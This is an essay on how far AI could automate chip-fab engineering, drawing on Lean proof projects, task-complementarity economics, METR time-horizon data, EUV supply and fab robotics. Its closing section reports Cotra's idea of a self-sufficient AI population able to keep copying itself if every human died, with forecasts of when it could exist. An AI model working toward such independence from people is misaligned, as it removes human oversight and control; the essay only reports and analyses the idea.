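Agents connected 29,500 intermediate theorems for Fermat's Last Theorem, but this doesn't show that they could manage 1,000 manufacturing steps, because Lean does most of the connecting. Suppose theorem C follows from A and B. One agent can prove that A and B together imply C while two others prove A and B. The agent working on C needs only the exact statements of A and B, not their proofs. If Lean accepts all three proofs, C is proved, and nobody has to check how they fit together.

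The checking has to be exact for this to work at such a scale. If each of the 29,500 theorems had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error that the checker missed, the whole proof would have about a 5 per cent chance of being free of errors (0.9999 to the power of 29,500).

Exact checking was not enough by itself. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that records which statements depend on which. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that the platform breaks a large theorem into small proof obligations, which people and agents can work on in parallel. An agent can look up which pieces are ready to work on, much as a fab's scheduler picks the next lot.

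Somebody also has to choose the statements to prove, since Lean doesn't check whether a statement is useful, and agents can waste days on a false one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents repeated the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. They did start with a list of 60 statements to prove, 47 lemmas from the earlier proof and a one-sentence sketch of the route. Axiom also gave the agents working on finite groups a blueprint with 108 milestones, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups,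 formalized in Lean*. In both projects, mathematicians had found the route long before.

The agents did have to correct the published record, at 34 noteworthy points by Axiom's count. The most serious correction required an alternative route and a new result in group theory. This resembles an integration engineer's work more than the rest of the project does. But Lean had identified exactly where the argument failed, and finding where a process fails is often the hardest part of solving a problem in a fab.

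A fab checks only some of a wafer's properties between steps. After step 50, it measures the film's thickness and perhaps a few other properties, but later steps act on the whole wafer, including any hydrogen, internal stress and stray particles that weren't measured. In the proof assistant Lean, by contrast, a later proof can use only the statement of an earlier theorem. A fab step that worked last month may also have drifted since, which can't happen to a proved theorem.

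Fabs can get somewhat closer to mathematics. After the blisters, engineers could add a hydrogen limit to the film's specification, so the next fault of this kind would show up at step 50. A mature process has many such limits, each added because of an earlier fault, but a new node needs others that nobody has thought of yet.

### One agent or many?

If boundaries are only partly checked, the agents on either side have to tell each other things that no specification requires, which they do not yet do very well. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as lasting colleagues. In one of Anthropic's experiments, several agents each held some of the facts needed to make a decision. The Chinese news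 site Huxiu reports that such groups found the best option at most about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in four simulated settings, including sharing a computing budget and ordering food for a group. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. In the shared-budget setting, it helped to name a leader and state the priorities clearly. A fab does roughly the same when it appoints an integration engineer.

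These settings are much simpler than a fab, but they suggest that giving each department its own agent would partly recreate the blister problem. One agent would know about the film and another about the furnace, and each might fail to mention a fact the other needed. Ngo's objection to Drexler, that people can't always divide understanding cleanly among services, looks stronger here than it did for recipe tuning. A single model with access to every department's records seems better, even if it uses specialised tools for the measurements and calculations.

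### One more task, or a general ability?

Some of this work does turn into ordinary tasks. Once an engineer has linked the blisters to hydrogen, a simple limit on a measurement can catch the same fault from then on. But before that first diagnosis, nobody can list which facts will matter. They may come from chemistry, the service history of a furnace or a change that another department thought harmless. Engineers can't give a specialised system the right inputs when most of the job is finding out what those inputs are. Bensinger similarly argues that a scientific reasoner has to choose which parts of the world to think about.

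The argument that applied science requires a general AI is strongest for choosing problems and connecting steps. A fab with only specialised systems would need people to connect them, especially at each new node. But an AI can have this ability in part, and the argument goes too far if it assumes otherwise. Opus 5.5 already chooses experiments more efficiently than experts on small problems, though it is not the STEM-level AGI that Bensinger had in mind. A general model might learn to connect the steps involved in familiar kinds of fault years before it could handle the strangest ones, which engineers would handle until then.

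A chipmaker could use its own records to test how far today's models have got. It could mix proposed changes that led to past faults with ones that proved harmless, then ask a model which to hold back and why. The score would have to penalize the model for delaying harmless changes, since a model that objected to everything would catch every fault. If the model held back the new nitride film and gave hydrogen as the reason, it would have made the connection five weeks before the first blister.

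## How automated tasks add up, and where thresholds come from

If a fab automates nearly everything and leaves people only the work of connecting the steps, it could gain a great deal or almost nothing. The gain depends on how strictly the tasks rely on one another and on how engineers use the time the software saves.

### Amdahl's law

Take a team that does one job from start to finish in T hours. Software takes over a share p of those hours and works s times as fast as the people did, so the job now takes

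(1 − p)T + pT/s

hours. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 to show how little some programs would gain from extra processors, and engineers now call the formula Amdahl's law.

Suppose that bringing a new etch into production takes 100 hours of engineering, and software can do 90 of them. At ten times human speed, the software needs 9 hours and the whole job takes 19, which is 5.3 times as fast as before. At a hundred times human speed, the job takes 10.9 hours. Even infinitely fast software can't bring it below 10, because people still do ten hours of the work. If that software could also do half of those ten hours, the job would take 5. Making an AI faster at the tasks it already does therefore soon stops helping much, and the way to gain more is to automate new tasks.

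### Twenty tasks, all of them needed

Amdahl's law describes one team that can turn to whatever work is left. A fab has specialists, who may not be able to. Economists have a more general formula that covers both cases. Suppose a result depends on N equally important tasks, and x_i is the amount of task i that gets done. Output is

Y = ((x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + x_N^ρ) / N)^(1/ρ)

where ρ sets how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If ρ is 1, Y is the ordinary average, and any task can stand in for any other. If ρ is below zero, the tasks are complementary, and output falls to zero when any one of them does. At ρ = −1, Y is the harmonic mean, which the small values dominate. As ρ goes towards minus infinity, Y approaches the smallest x, so only the scarcest task matters. Economists call this strict complementarity.

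Start with one worker on each task, so that every x is 1 and Y is 1. Software then takes over all but m of the tasks and does them in unlimited amounts. When x is huge and ρ is negative, x^ρ is practically zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum. If the freed workers can't do the remaining tasks, each of those still contributes 1, and

Y = (m/N)^(1/ρ) = (N/m)^(−1/ρ)

If the freed workers can move, and they spread out evenly, each remaining task has N/m workers. Then

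Y = ((m/N) × (N/m)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (N/m)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Letting people move therefore multiplies the gain by N/m for any value of ρ. The table shows output for 20 tasks, relative to a starting output of 1.

| Tasks automated | ρ = −1, workers move | ρ = −1, workers stay | ρ = −4, workers move | ρ = −4, workers stay | Strict, workers move | Strict, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
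| 18 | 100 | 10 | 18 | 1.8 | 10 | 1 |
| 19 | 400 | 20 | 42 | 2.1 | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The last column shows the sharp threshold that people often expect from AI. Suppose AI takes over one task a year for 20 years, with no leaps in its abilities. If the tasks are strictly complementary and workers stay where they are, output doesn't change for 19 years and then shoots up. If workers can move between tasks, output rises by 5 per cent in the first year, has doubled after ten years, and doubles in the nineteenth year alone. The AI is the same in both cases, so the threshold must come from how the tasks depend on each other and whether workers can move between them.

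The earlier example, in which engineers automate nine of ten tasks with hardly any effect, assumed that workers stay at their original tasks. If the nine people whose tasks were automated could have joined the tenth, output could have risen tenfold. Ngo more or less assumes that workers can move in this way when he replies to Yudkowsky that humans will fill in for whatever AI can't do. The formula also shows how much this assumption matters to Karnofsky's worry about an AI that automates 99 per cent of scientific work. With strict complementarity, such an AI multiplies output by 100 if everybody can move to the last 1 per cent, and leaves it unchanged if nobody can.

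A real fab is somewhere in between. Once recipe tuning is automated, a process engineer could learn to investigate defects, but probably not within a month, and ten people can't diagnose a fault ten times as fast as one. A company can move money between departments more easily than people, using what it saves in one to hire for another, but somebody has to train the new staff.

Strict complementarity is also an exaggeration. It fits the manufacturing steps well, because good lithography can't make up for a missing etch, but it fits the engineering less well. A better simulator can replace some test wafers, and an integration engineer who is short of help with one step can sometimes redesign the process to avoid it.

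### When one weak step spoils the rest

Output can also depend on how reliably each task gets done. The economist Michael Kremer published a model of this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability q, the whole job succeeds with probability q^n. A 20-step job, like the language model's plans, succeeds only 36 per cent of the time if each step works 95 per cent of the time, but 98 per cent of the time if each step works 99.9 per cent of the time.

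Improving one step raises the whole job's success rate more when the other steps are already reliable, so the last improvements to a process add the most. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and an AI raises the reliability of one from 95 to 99.9 per cent. If the other 19 steps are still at 95 per cent, the job's success rate rises by less than 2 points, from 35.8 to 37.7 per cent. If they are already at 99.9 per cent, it rises by almost 5 points, from 93.2 to 98.0 per cent.

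Gradual improvement at each step can look like a threshold from outside. Suppose an AI does all 20 steps of a job, failing at each one 20 per cent of the time, and that its failure rate halves every year. It would complete the whole job 1 per cent of the time at first, then 12, 36, 60 and 78 per cent of the time over the next four years. A fab would probably reject the system at the start and be using it four years later.

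As with the language model's plans, the effect mostly disappears if someone notices each failure immediately and repeats the step. So reliability creates a threshold mainly where faults stay hidden, like the hydrogen in the nitride film.

In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey applies the O-ring idea to invention. He argues that when AI automates the early stages of discovery, people move to the remaining bottlenecks, such as clinical trials or large-scale manufacturing. Under the formula, partial automation yields substantial gains when workers move this way, though Frey offers the argument as a reason for doubt about AI.

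### What economists assume about bottlenecks

Economic models of automated research differ mainly in how severe they make the bottlenecks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and testing. They multiply a team's productivity at the four stages to get its overall productivity:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Knowledge then grows at a rate of ω times the number of scientists. Any stage can hold research back, since ω is the product of the productivities at each stage and is zero if any of them is zero. But these bottlenecks are mild, because doubling productivity at one stage doubles the total, however low it is at the others. If AI made designing tests a hundred times more productive, research as a whole would go a hundred times faster.

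Their expectations are moderate for a different reason. They assume that some tasks will stay hard for AI over roughly the next ten years, mainly those that have little data and need judgement. Much of a yield engineer's work is like this, though the earlier results on choosing experiments suggest that it may not stay hard for that long. They would also count a rise in economic growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year as a transformation, which is a fairly low bar.

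In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) assumes stronger bottlenecks by setting ρ below zero in the formula. His research team chooses the best split of a fixed budget between people and machines. Money saved on an automated task goes to the remaining ones, which has the same effect as letting workers move between tasks. If machines cost almost nothing, the speed-up from automation is again (N/m)^(1 − 1/ρ). With ρ at −1 and one of four stages automated, progress speeds up by a factor of at most (4/3)², or about 1.8, whereas the speed-up in Agrawal and colleagues' product has no limit.

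In his main example, ρ is −1, and machines already do half of the research tasks and account for a third of the spending. Making those machines infinitely productive would make progress 2.25 times as fast. Giving machines all the other tasks too, at their present productivity, would by coincidence have the same effect. With both changes, the speed of progress would have no upper limit. Progress would be 4 times as fast if infinitely productive machines took over 25 per cent of the tasks that people do now, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90 per cent.

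Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. In this example, machines can't achieve that until they take over about half of people's remaining tasks, however capable they are. If they take over 60 per cent, they must also become about 100 times as productive as today's machines. At 80 per cent, about 10 times is enough. This is a gradual sort of threshold, because output rises steadily on both sides of it.

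These results depend on ρ, and the evidence about ρ is thin. Jones relies on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that ρ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median one. But they estimated it from differences between the people in research teams, and machines may combine differently. Jones also argues, more informally, that his computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't progressed at anything like that rate.

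Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes a similar argument from history. Software libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment have automated significant parts of research without causing explosive progress. This supports complementarity but doesn't show how strong it is. If those tools automated a quarter of research tasks and people moved to the remaining ones, the formula predicts a gain of 1.3 times under strict complementarity and 1.8 times at ρ = −1. The difference between those gains would be undetectable when spread over several decades.

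But the difference becomes large once many tasks are automated. Epoch AI cites an estimate of how easily American manufacturers substitute machines for workers, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If tasks in a fab combined with that ρ, automating half of them would raise output about tenfold. At ρ = −1 it would raise output fourfold, and under strict complementarity twofold. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for chip engineering.

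Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same approach to the whole economy in 2019. Their model shows that a lot of automation can produce ordinary, steady growth. If machines take over 3 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, N/m rises by about 3 per cent a year and, with ρ at −1, output rises by about 6 per cent a year. Growth accelerated in the earlier example because machines took over a constant number of tasks each year rather than a constant share. One task was 5 per cent of the human tasks at first and half of them near the end. In either case, growth can explode if machines take over every task, because an economy can then put its output into more machines without running short of people.

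These gains may also fade. Jones notes that each improvement seems to make the next one harder, and cites evidence of this for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A fab that suddenly doubled its research productivity might therefore see its fastest progress in the first few years.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The models above measure how much automation adds. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asks what would happen to a sector if all its people, or all its AIs, disappeared. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three milestones. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human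 partner now hinders the machine.

By this standard, farming has not even reached adequacy. Cotra thinks that giving up all farm machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90 per cent. Removing all the people would cut them by 100 per cent, because the machines would stand idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines are complementary.

The 20-task formula shows how an AI could pass these milestones. Suppose ρ is −1, a person does every task at level 1, and an AI does 19 of them at level 10. The better of the two does each task, and nobody moves between tasks. Only the AI's level at the last task changes from row to row.

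| AI's level at the last task | Output with both | Output without people | Output without AI | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 0.2 | 1 | Adequacy |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 1 | Parity |
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 1 | Supremacy, if working with people costs anything |

At parity, the AI is still ten times worse than a person at the last task. Actual output stays at 6.9 while the AI passes adequacy and parity, because a person keeps doing that task. Governments that watch only output would miss both milestones. Cotra argues that adequacy will be hard to notice because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. In 2026, she doubted that AI research had reached adequacy, but wasn't sure.

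Frey disputes that supremacy would follow from general AI. The AI would have to outperform people using AI, and he expects people and AI to have different blind spots. He gives the example of Go, where researchers showed in 2023 that an amateur could beat the top programs by steering them into unusual positions. The concern is fair for a fab, where unusual conditions arise constantly. But the example only shows that people can be useful partners for some time after AI overtakes them, and in chess they eventually stopped being useful.

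Cotra expects AI research to pass all three milestones before AI production, meaning chips, fabs, their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She expected research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. At parity, AI companies would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thinks the AIs they produced could learn new skills from far less data, including how to control robots and make semiconductors. Automating production would then mainly require installing the AI in enough places and building enough robots.

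Production does seem likely to come later, since it needs a wide range of physical skills and most of the intellectual ones. The short gap she expects is more doubtful. Epoch AI points out that AI research needs computing power for experiments, so extra researchers may soon be waiting for chips. If so, AI research could stall before it produced the fast learners her argument relies on, and it would then need more chips from the fabs it was supposed to automate.

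The best public evidence on AI research comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance explained roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Removing AI would therefore slow the company by about 40 per cent. If Cotra is right, removing the people would stop it almost completely, so the company was still well short of parity between the two.

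The estimate is uncertain. Depending on the analysis, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI's account of its own researchers fits a model with complementary tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from rising as fast. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Even within one company's AI research, some tasks are much further from automation than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents can complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour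 research tasks without help. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running trained models.

### How far apart the tasks might fall

METR's measurements of time horizons give a rough idea of the speed. METR gives AI models tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs, and fits a curve that predicts each model's chance of success from the length. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which its predicted chance is one half. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours.

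When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If D is the doubling time, two tasks of lengths L₁ and L₂ come within reach

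D × log₂(L₂/L₁)

apart. For tasks whose lengths differ a hundredfold, this is 3.6 × 6.64, or about 24 months. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would be nearly four years.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of human times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error of that size shifts every date by about four months and leaves the gaps between dates unchanged. The evidence is weaker for long tasks, because in an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

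The hundredfold calculation is less reliable for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore takes much less progress than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises nearly the way METR assumed.

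Even people who study these trends have trouble predicting them. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so it may understate progress on the old scale.

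### Why chip work may not follow

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can usually check the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons followed similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and that across all economically valuable work they should range over several orders of magnitude. If a fab task is as hard for AI as a software task a thousand times as long, the formula puts it three years behind software tasks of its own length, provided that the trend is equally fast for fab tasks. That is a big assumption. A general model's abilities tend to rise together, so some progress on fab tasks is likely, but not necessarily at the same rate.

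AI already performs worse in ordinary office work than in tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google see in their own research work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that is a delay of about a year and a half. Naam adds that the gap is growing, so the delay may be longer. Even these figures come from software companies, which record nearly everything they do on computers.

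The gap is probably widest for tasks that are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can score the answers, but that such training is much harder when success takes a long time to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 were at least "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. A change to a chip process can take months to confirm, in addition to the physical delays that no AI can avoid.

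Human working time is also a poor measure of difficulty in a fab. Heating two wafers to look for blisters takes less than a day, but the hard part is thinking of the test. An engineer may spend three weeks on a recipe mostly because the machine is busy, and that wait doesn't make the recipe any harder for an AI to choose. Ranking fab tasks by how long they take people could therefore be a bad guide to which ones AI will manage first.

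A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for work without good checks. By the O-ring formula, a chain of 20 tasks that each succeed half the time works about once in a million attempts, or about once in 87 if each task succeeds 80 per cent of the time. METR says that measuring horizons at 99 per cent would need many more tasks, and very short ones, so nobody knows how long a task today's models can do that reliably. Many tasks in a fab may not be automated until AI succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, or until somebody invents an easy check that makes 80 per cent good enough.

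If chip work did keep pace with software, people would have less time to adapt. Suppose a fab's 20 tasks were strictly complementary, and their difficulties were spread evenly over the hundredfold range. Software would take over one task about every five weeks. If engineers could move freely between tasks, output would double in the first 11 months and rise another tenfold in the next 11. But hardly anyone can retrain in five weeks, so most engineers would stay in their old specialities, and output would change little until the last task was automated after two years. Rapid AI progress can therefore make the threshold sharper. If the same 20 tasks were automated over 20 years, a young process engineer could retrain several times, and the fab would gain from each task as it was automated.

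## Physical work and waiting time

Even if an AI could do all of a fab's mental work, from tuning recipes to tracing a fault across 300 steps, the fab would still need machines, buildings, repairs and months of processing. By Amdahl's law, this remaining physical work limits the speed-up, but the law can't be used to determine how long the work takes or whether anyone could shorten it.

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States has estimated how chipmaking capacity would change if an AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer started from a forecast that the world's capacity to make advanced chips will grow by 14 per cent a year. With the AI, the engineer expects capacity to grow 20 to 30 per cent faster, at 16.8 to 18.2 per cent a year, over the next two to three years. After three years, capacity would be 59 to 65 per cent above today's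 instead of 48 per cent, so fabs could make about 8 to 11 per cent more advanced chips than without the AI.

The engineer calls the figure a guess, but is 70 to 80 per cent confident about the bottlenecks behind it. The estimate already assumes that AI could prevent office work from causing delays. The main constraint is the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs about $300 million, and assembling one and setting it up in a fab takes seven to nine months. A new fab takes two to four years to build, and then has to go through its yield ramp. Some faults appear only in volume production, so a pattern that prints perfectly on test wafers may fail when the fab processes 1,000 wafers a day. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for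 weeks or months before slow-developing faults show up.

### How many machines can ASML make?

The engineer puts the supply of EUV machines at about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. Only the yearly figure can be right. ASML (2025) reported selling 67 new lithography machines in the second quarter of 2025 and 66 in the third, but those totals include older types that use longer wavelengths. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, lists 48 EUV machines for 2025 and 44 for 2024. The company can make roughly 65 standard EUV machines in 2026.

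That number is rising quickly. In July, ASML (2026) planned to add 30 per cent for 2027 and was investigating another 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring the number to about 110 machines a year if the second increase builds on the first. By October it was looking for ways to add more, according to Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). But Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026) reports that planned supply won't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) thought that TSMC might get 38 EUV machines in 2027, though it wanted about 45.

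By a rough calculation, these plans could raise growth in the number of machines from 14 to about 18 per cent a year within two years. Suppose fabs own 100 machines and 14 more arrive this year. If deliveries then rise by 30 per cent a year, 18.2 machines arrive next year and 23.7 the year after, which is growth of 16.0 and then 17.9 per cent. The calculation ignores old machines going out of use and new ones being faster, and it assumes that the rest of the fab keeps up. The increase is about what the engineer expected from automating all office work, but ASML is planning it simply because customers want more machines. Supply is therefore less rigid than the estimate suggests, though still far from the 200 machines a year, reached within two years, that the engineer says would be a reason to reconsider.

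Fabs can also get more out of machines they already own. Nordqvist reports that ASML's sales from servicing and upgrading installed machines reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Mental work helps with upgrades. ASML already uses AI to improve the order of its own production steps and to diagnose machines in the field, though its suppliers still have to grind the optics.

### Which delays are really fixed?

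The engineer treats the months that a wafer spends in the fab as a physical limit. Much of that time is queueing, though, and Rapidus hopes to get it down to 50 days. It also matters how many runs engineers need. If a problem takes n runs one after another, with h months of analysis and w months of processing for each, the total is

T = n(h + w)

In a hypothetical project with six runs, each requiring four months of processing and one month of analysis, the work would take 30 months. An AI that did the analysis instantly would reduce this to 24 months. If it also chose experiments so well that three runs were enough, the total would be 12 months. Shortening the processing time to 50 days per run would reduce it further, to about five months. Making the analysis faster is probably the least valuable thing an AI could do here, because it saves only one month per run, while avoiding a run saves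 four months of processing.

Reliability tests are a real example of theory shortening a wait. Nobody can run a new chip for nine years to see whether it lasts, so engineers run it hot. For failures that heat speeds up in the usual way, the acceleration is

A = e^((E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both measured from absolute zero, E is the energy needed to set off the failure, and k is Boltzmann's constant. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, can then stand in for almost nine years. A hotter test would be quicker, but above some temperature chips begin to fail in ways they never would in use. So knowledge cut nine years to six weeks, and it may not be able to cut six weeks to a day.

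Some of the other delays matter less than they seem to. Poured concrete, for example, is strong enough to work on well before a month has passed, so builders don't normally wait that long. The time it takes to assemble lithography machines and the time wafers spend in the processing tools look much harder to avoid.

### What the physical work consists of

A 2026 analysis of how an industrial economy could run and reproduce itself without people is much more optimistic. It starts from the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaces all human labour with chips and robots at estimated prices. It then calculates what such an economy would have to produce to keep making more of itself. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear, leaving mainly construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry.

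The next step is to split the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, a US database of what people do at work, and weight each task by the number of people who do it. More than half of the work is either unnecessary in such an economy or could be done remotely. Another 6 per cent is operating machines such as cranes and lorries, and 8 per cent is perception, such as reading instruments or inspecting parts. The last 33 per cent needs movement and manual dexterity. Factory jobs account for half of this manual work and outdoor jobs for 32 per cent. Installation, maintenance and repair make up the other 18 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all the labour.

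This breakdown is useful for finding out which bodies the machines would need, but it measures labour rather than delay. It leaves out the time a wafer waits in a queue or a chip spends in a six-week test, because neither uses labour. It also misses the ASML bottleneck, since the people who assemble EUV machines are a tiny share of the workforce. The author also judged the construction tasks as a group instead of grading them one by one.

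People could keep doing the hardest manual tasks for a long time without limiting growth much. If machines did everything except that 6 per cent, and everybody else could retrain for it, output could grow about 17-fold before labour ran short. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a similar stage before robots take over physical work. They argue that human workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. A tenfold rise in five years would require growth of 58 per cent a year, more than three times the top of the engineer's range. However, their figure is for physical output in general, and chips are among the hardest things to make.

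### Could an AI that does office work run a robot?

The optimistic analysis depends on the claim that an AI able to do all remote work could also learn to operate robots. Some remote work is already physical, such as flying drones and driving underwater vehicles, so doing all of it would require reacting in real time, reasoning about space, predicting how objects move and learning on the job. A person with those skills can usually operate an unfamiliar machine passably after a few hours and well after a few months, and the author sees no reason why an AI with the same skills couldn't.

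Large models may be too slow to control a grip directly, but a smaller model can control the fast movements while the large model chooses only the next action. Several robotics companies already divide the work this way.

Robot hands are still much worse than human ones. The author argues that most work doesn't need good hands, and points to people who farm and weld with a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch. This is good evidence that intelligence can make up for a crude body, but those people still have eyes, balance and usually another hand. The author also concedes that the last work to be automated would be handling floppy things, such as cables, and working by feel where nobody can see. Both are common inside a fab's cramped machines.

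The claim depends heavily on how the AI is defined. The Samsung engineer's AI does "digital white collar work", and a system could write reports and analyse yield data without being able to predict how a stiff cable bends. If "all remote work" includes steering a robot, the claim is nearly true by definition, and the remaining doubt is when such an AI will exist.

### Robots that repair the machines

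The physical work left to people in a modern fab is mostly maintenance and repair. The Samsung engineer expects humanoid robots doing this work to raise output by perhaps less than 1 per cent, through fewer spoiled wafers. Purpose-built machines already carry the wafers, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses. Quicker repairs could add somewhat more. If maintenance takes up 10 per cent of a machine's time, doing it twice as fast would raise the machine's possible output by about 5.6 per cent, and eliminating it would raise it by about 11 per cent.

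Chipmakers evidently think it is worth trying. Samsung showed its plans at a conference in March, before it set up the robot team that Wang describes. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes a video in which a wheeled robot brings parts to a machine with abnormal readings and a humanoid takes them and does the work. The video illustrates a plan, so it is not evidence that the humanoid can do the job. SK hynix, another Korean memory maker, wants autonomous fabs by 2030 and is testing AI agents on the lines that package and test its chips, according to TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*.

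The industry as a whole expects to take longer. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* cites a survey in which the average forecast for fully automating preventive maintenance was 8.23 years, and 87.3 per cent named equipment not designed for automation as a major obstacle. So far there have been only isolated pilot projects. Shim adds in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler* that more than 97 per cent of the logistics for spare parts isn't suitable for robots, so a robot that can change a part may still be unable to unpack it.

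Rival companies are therefore working on common standards. Samsung, SK hynix and the American memory maker Micron are trying to agree on how fab robots recharge, so that any manufacturer's robot can use any charger (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). SEMI's Korean chapter has proposed a safety guideline for mobile robots in fabs (SEMI, 2026). SEMI's *New Standards Initiative Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters* (2026) announces groups on how maintenance robots should communicate and how to keep them safe.

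SEMI says the remaining problem is getting equipment, robots and data to work together, rather than technology. SEMI writes standards, so it would be inclined to take this view. But if it is even partly right, more capable AI would remove only part of the eight years. An AI could draft a standard in minutes, but rival companies would still have to accept it and then replace or modify machines that cost millions.

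### Could the AIs manage without us?

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AIs, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. This is a much stricter test of physical automation than her adequacy milestone for a single sector, because the AIs would also have to mine the quartz, maintain the power grid and eventually invent replacements for materials that ran out. Her definition counts only what people have built and handed over to AI, so an AI that could run a power station but has no robots there would not pass.

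She thinks such a population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In her view, physical bottlenecks, regulation and culture would delay adoption in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the AIs were capable enough.

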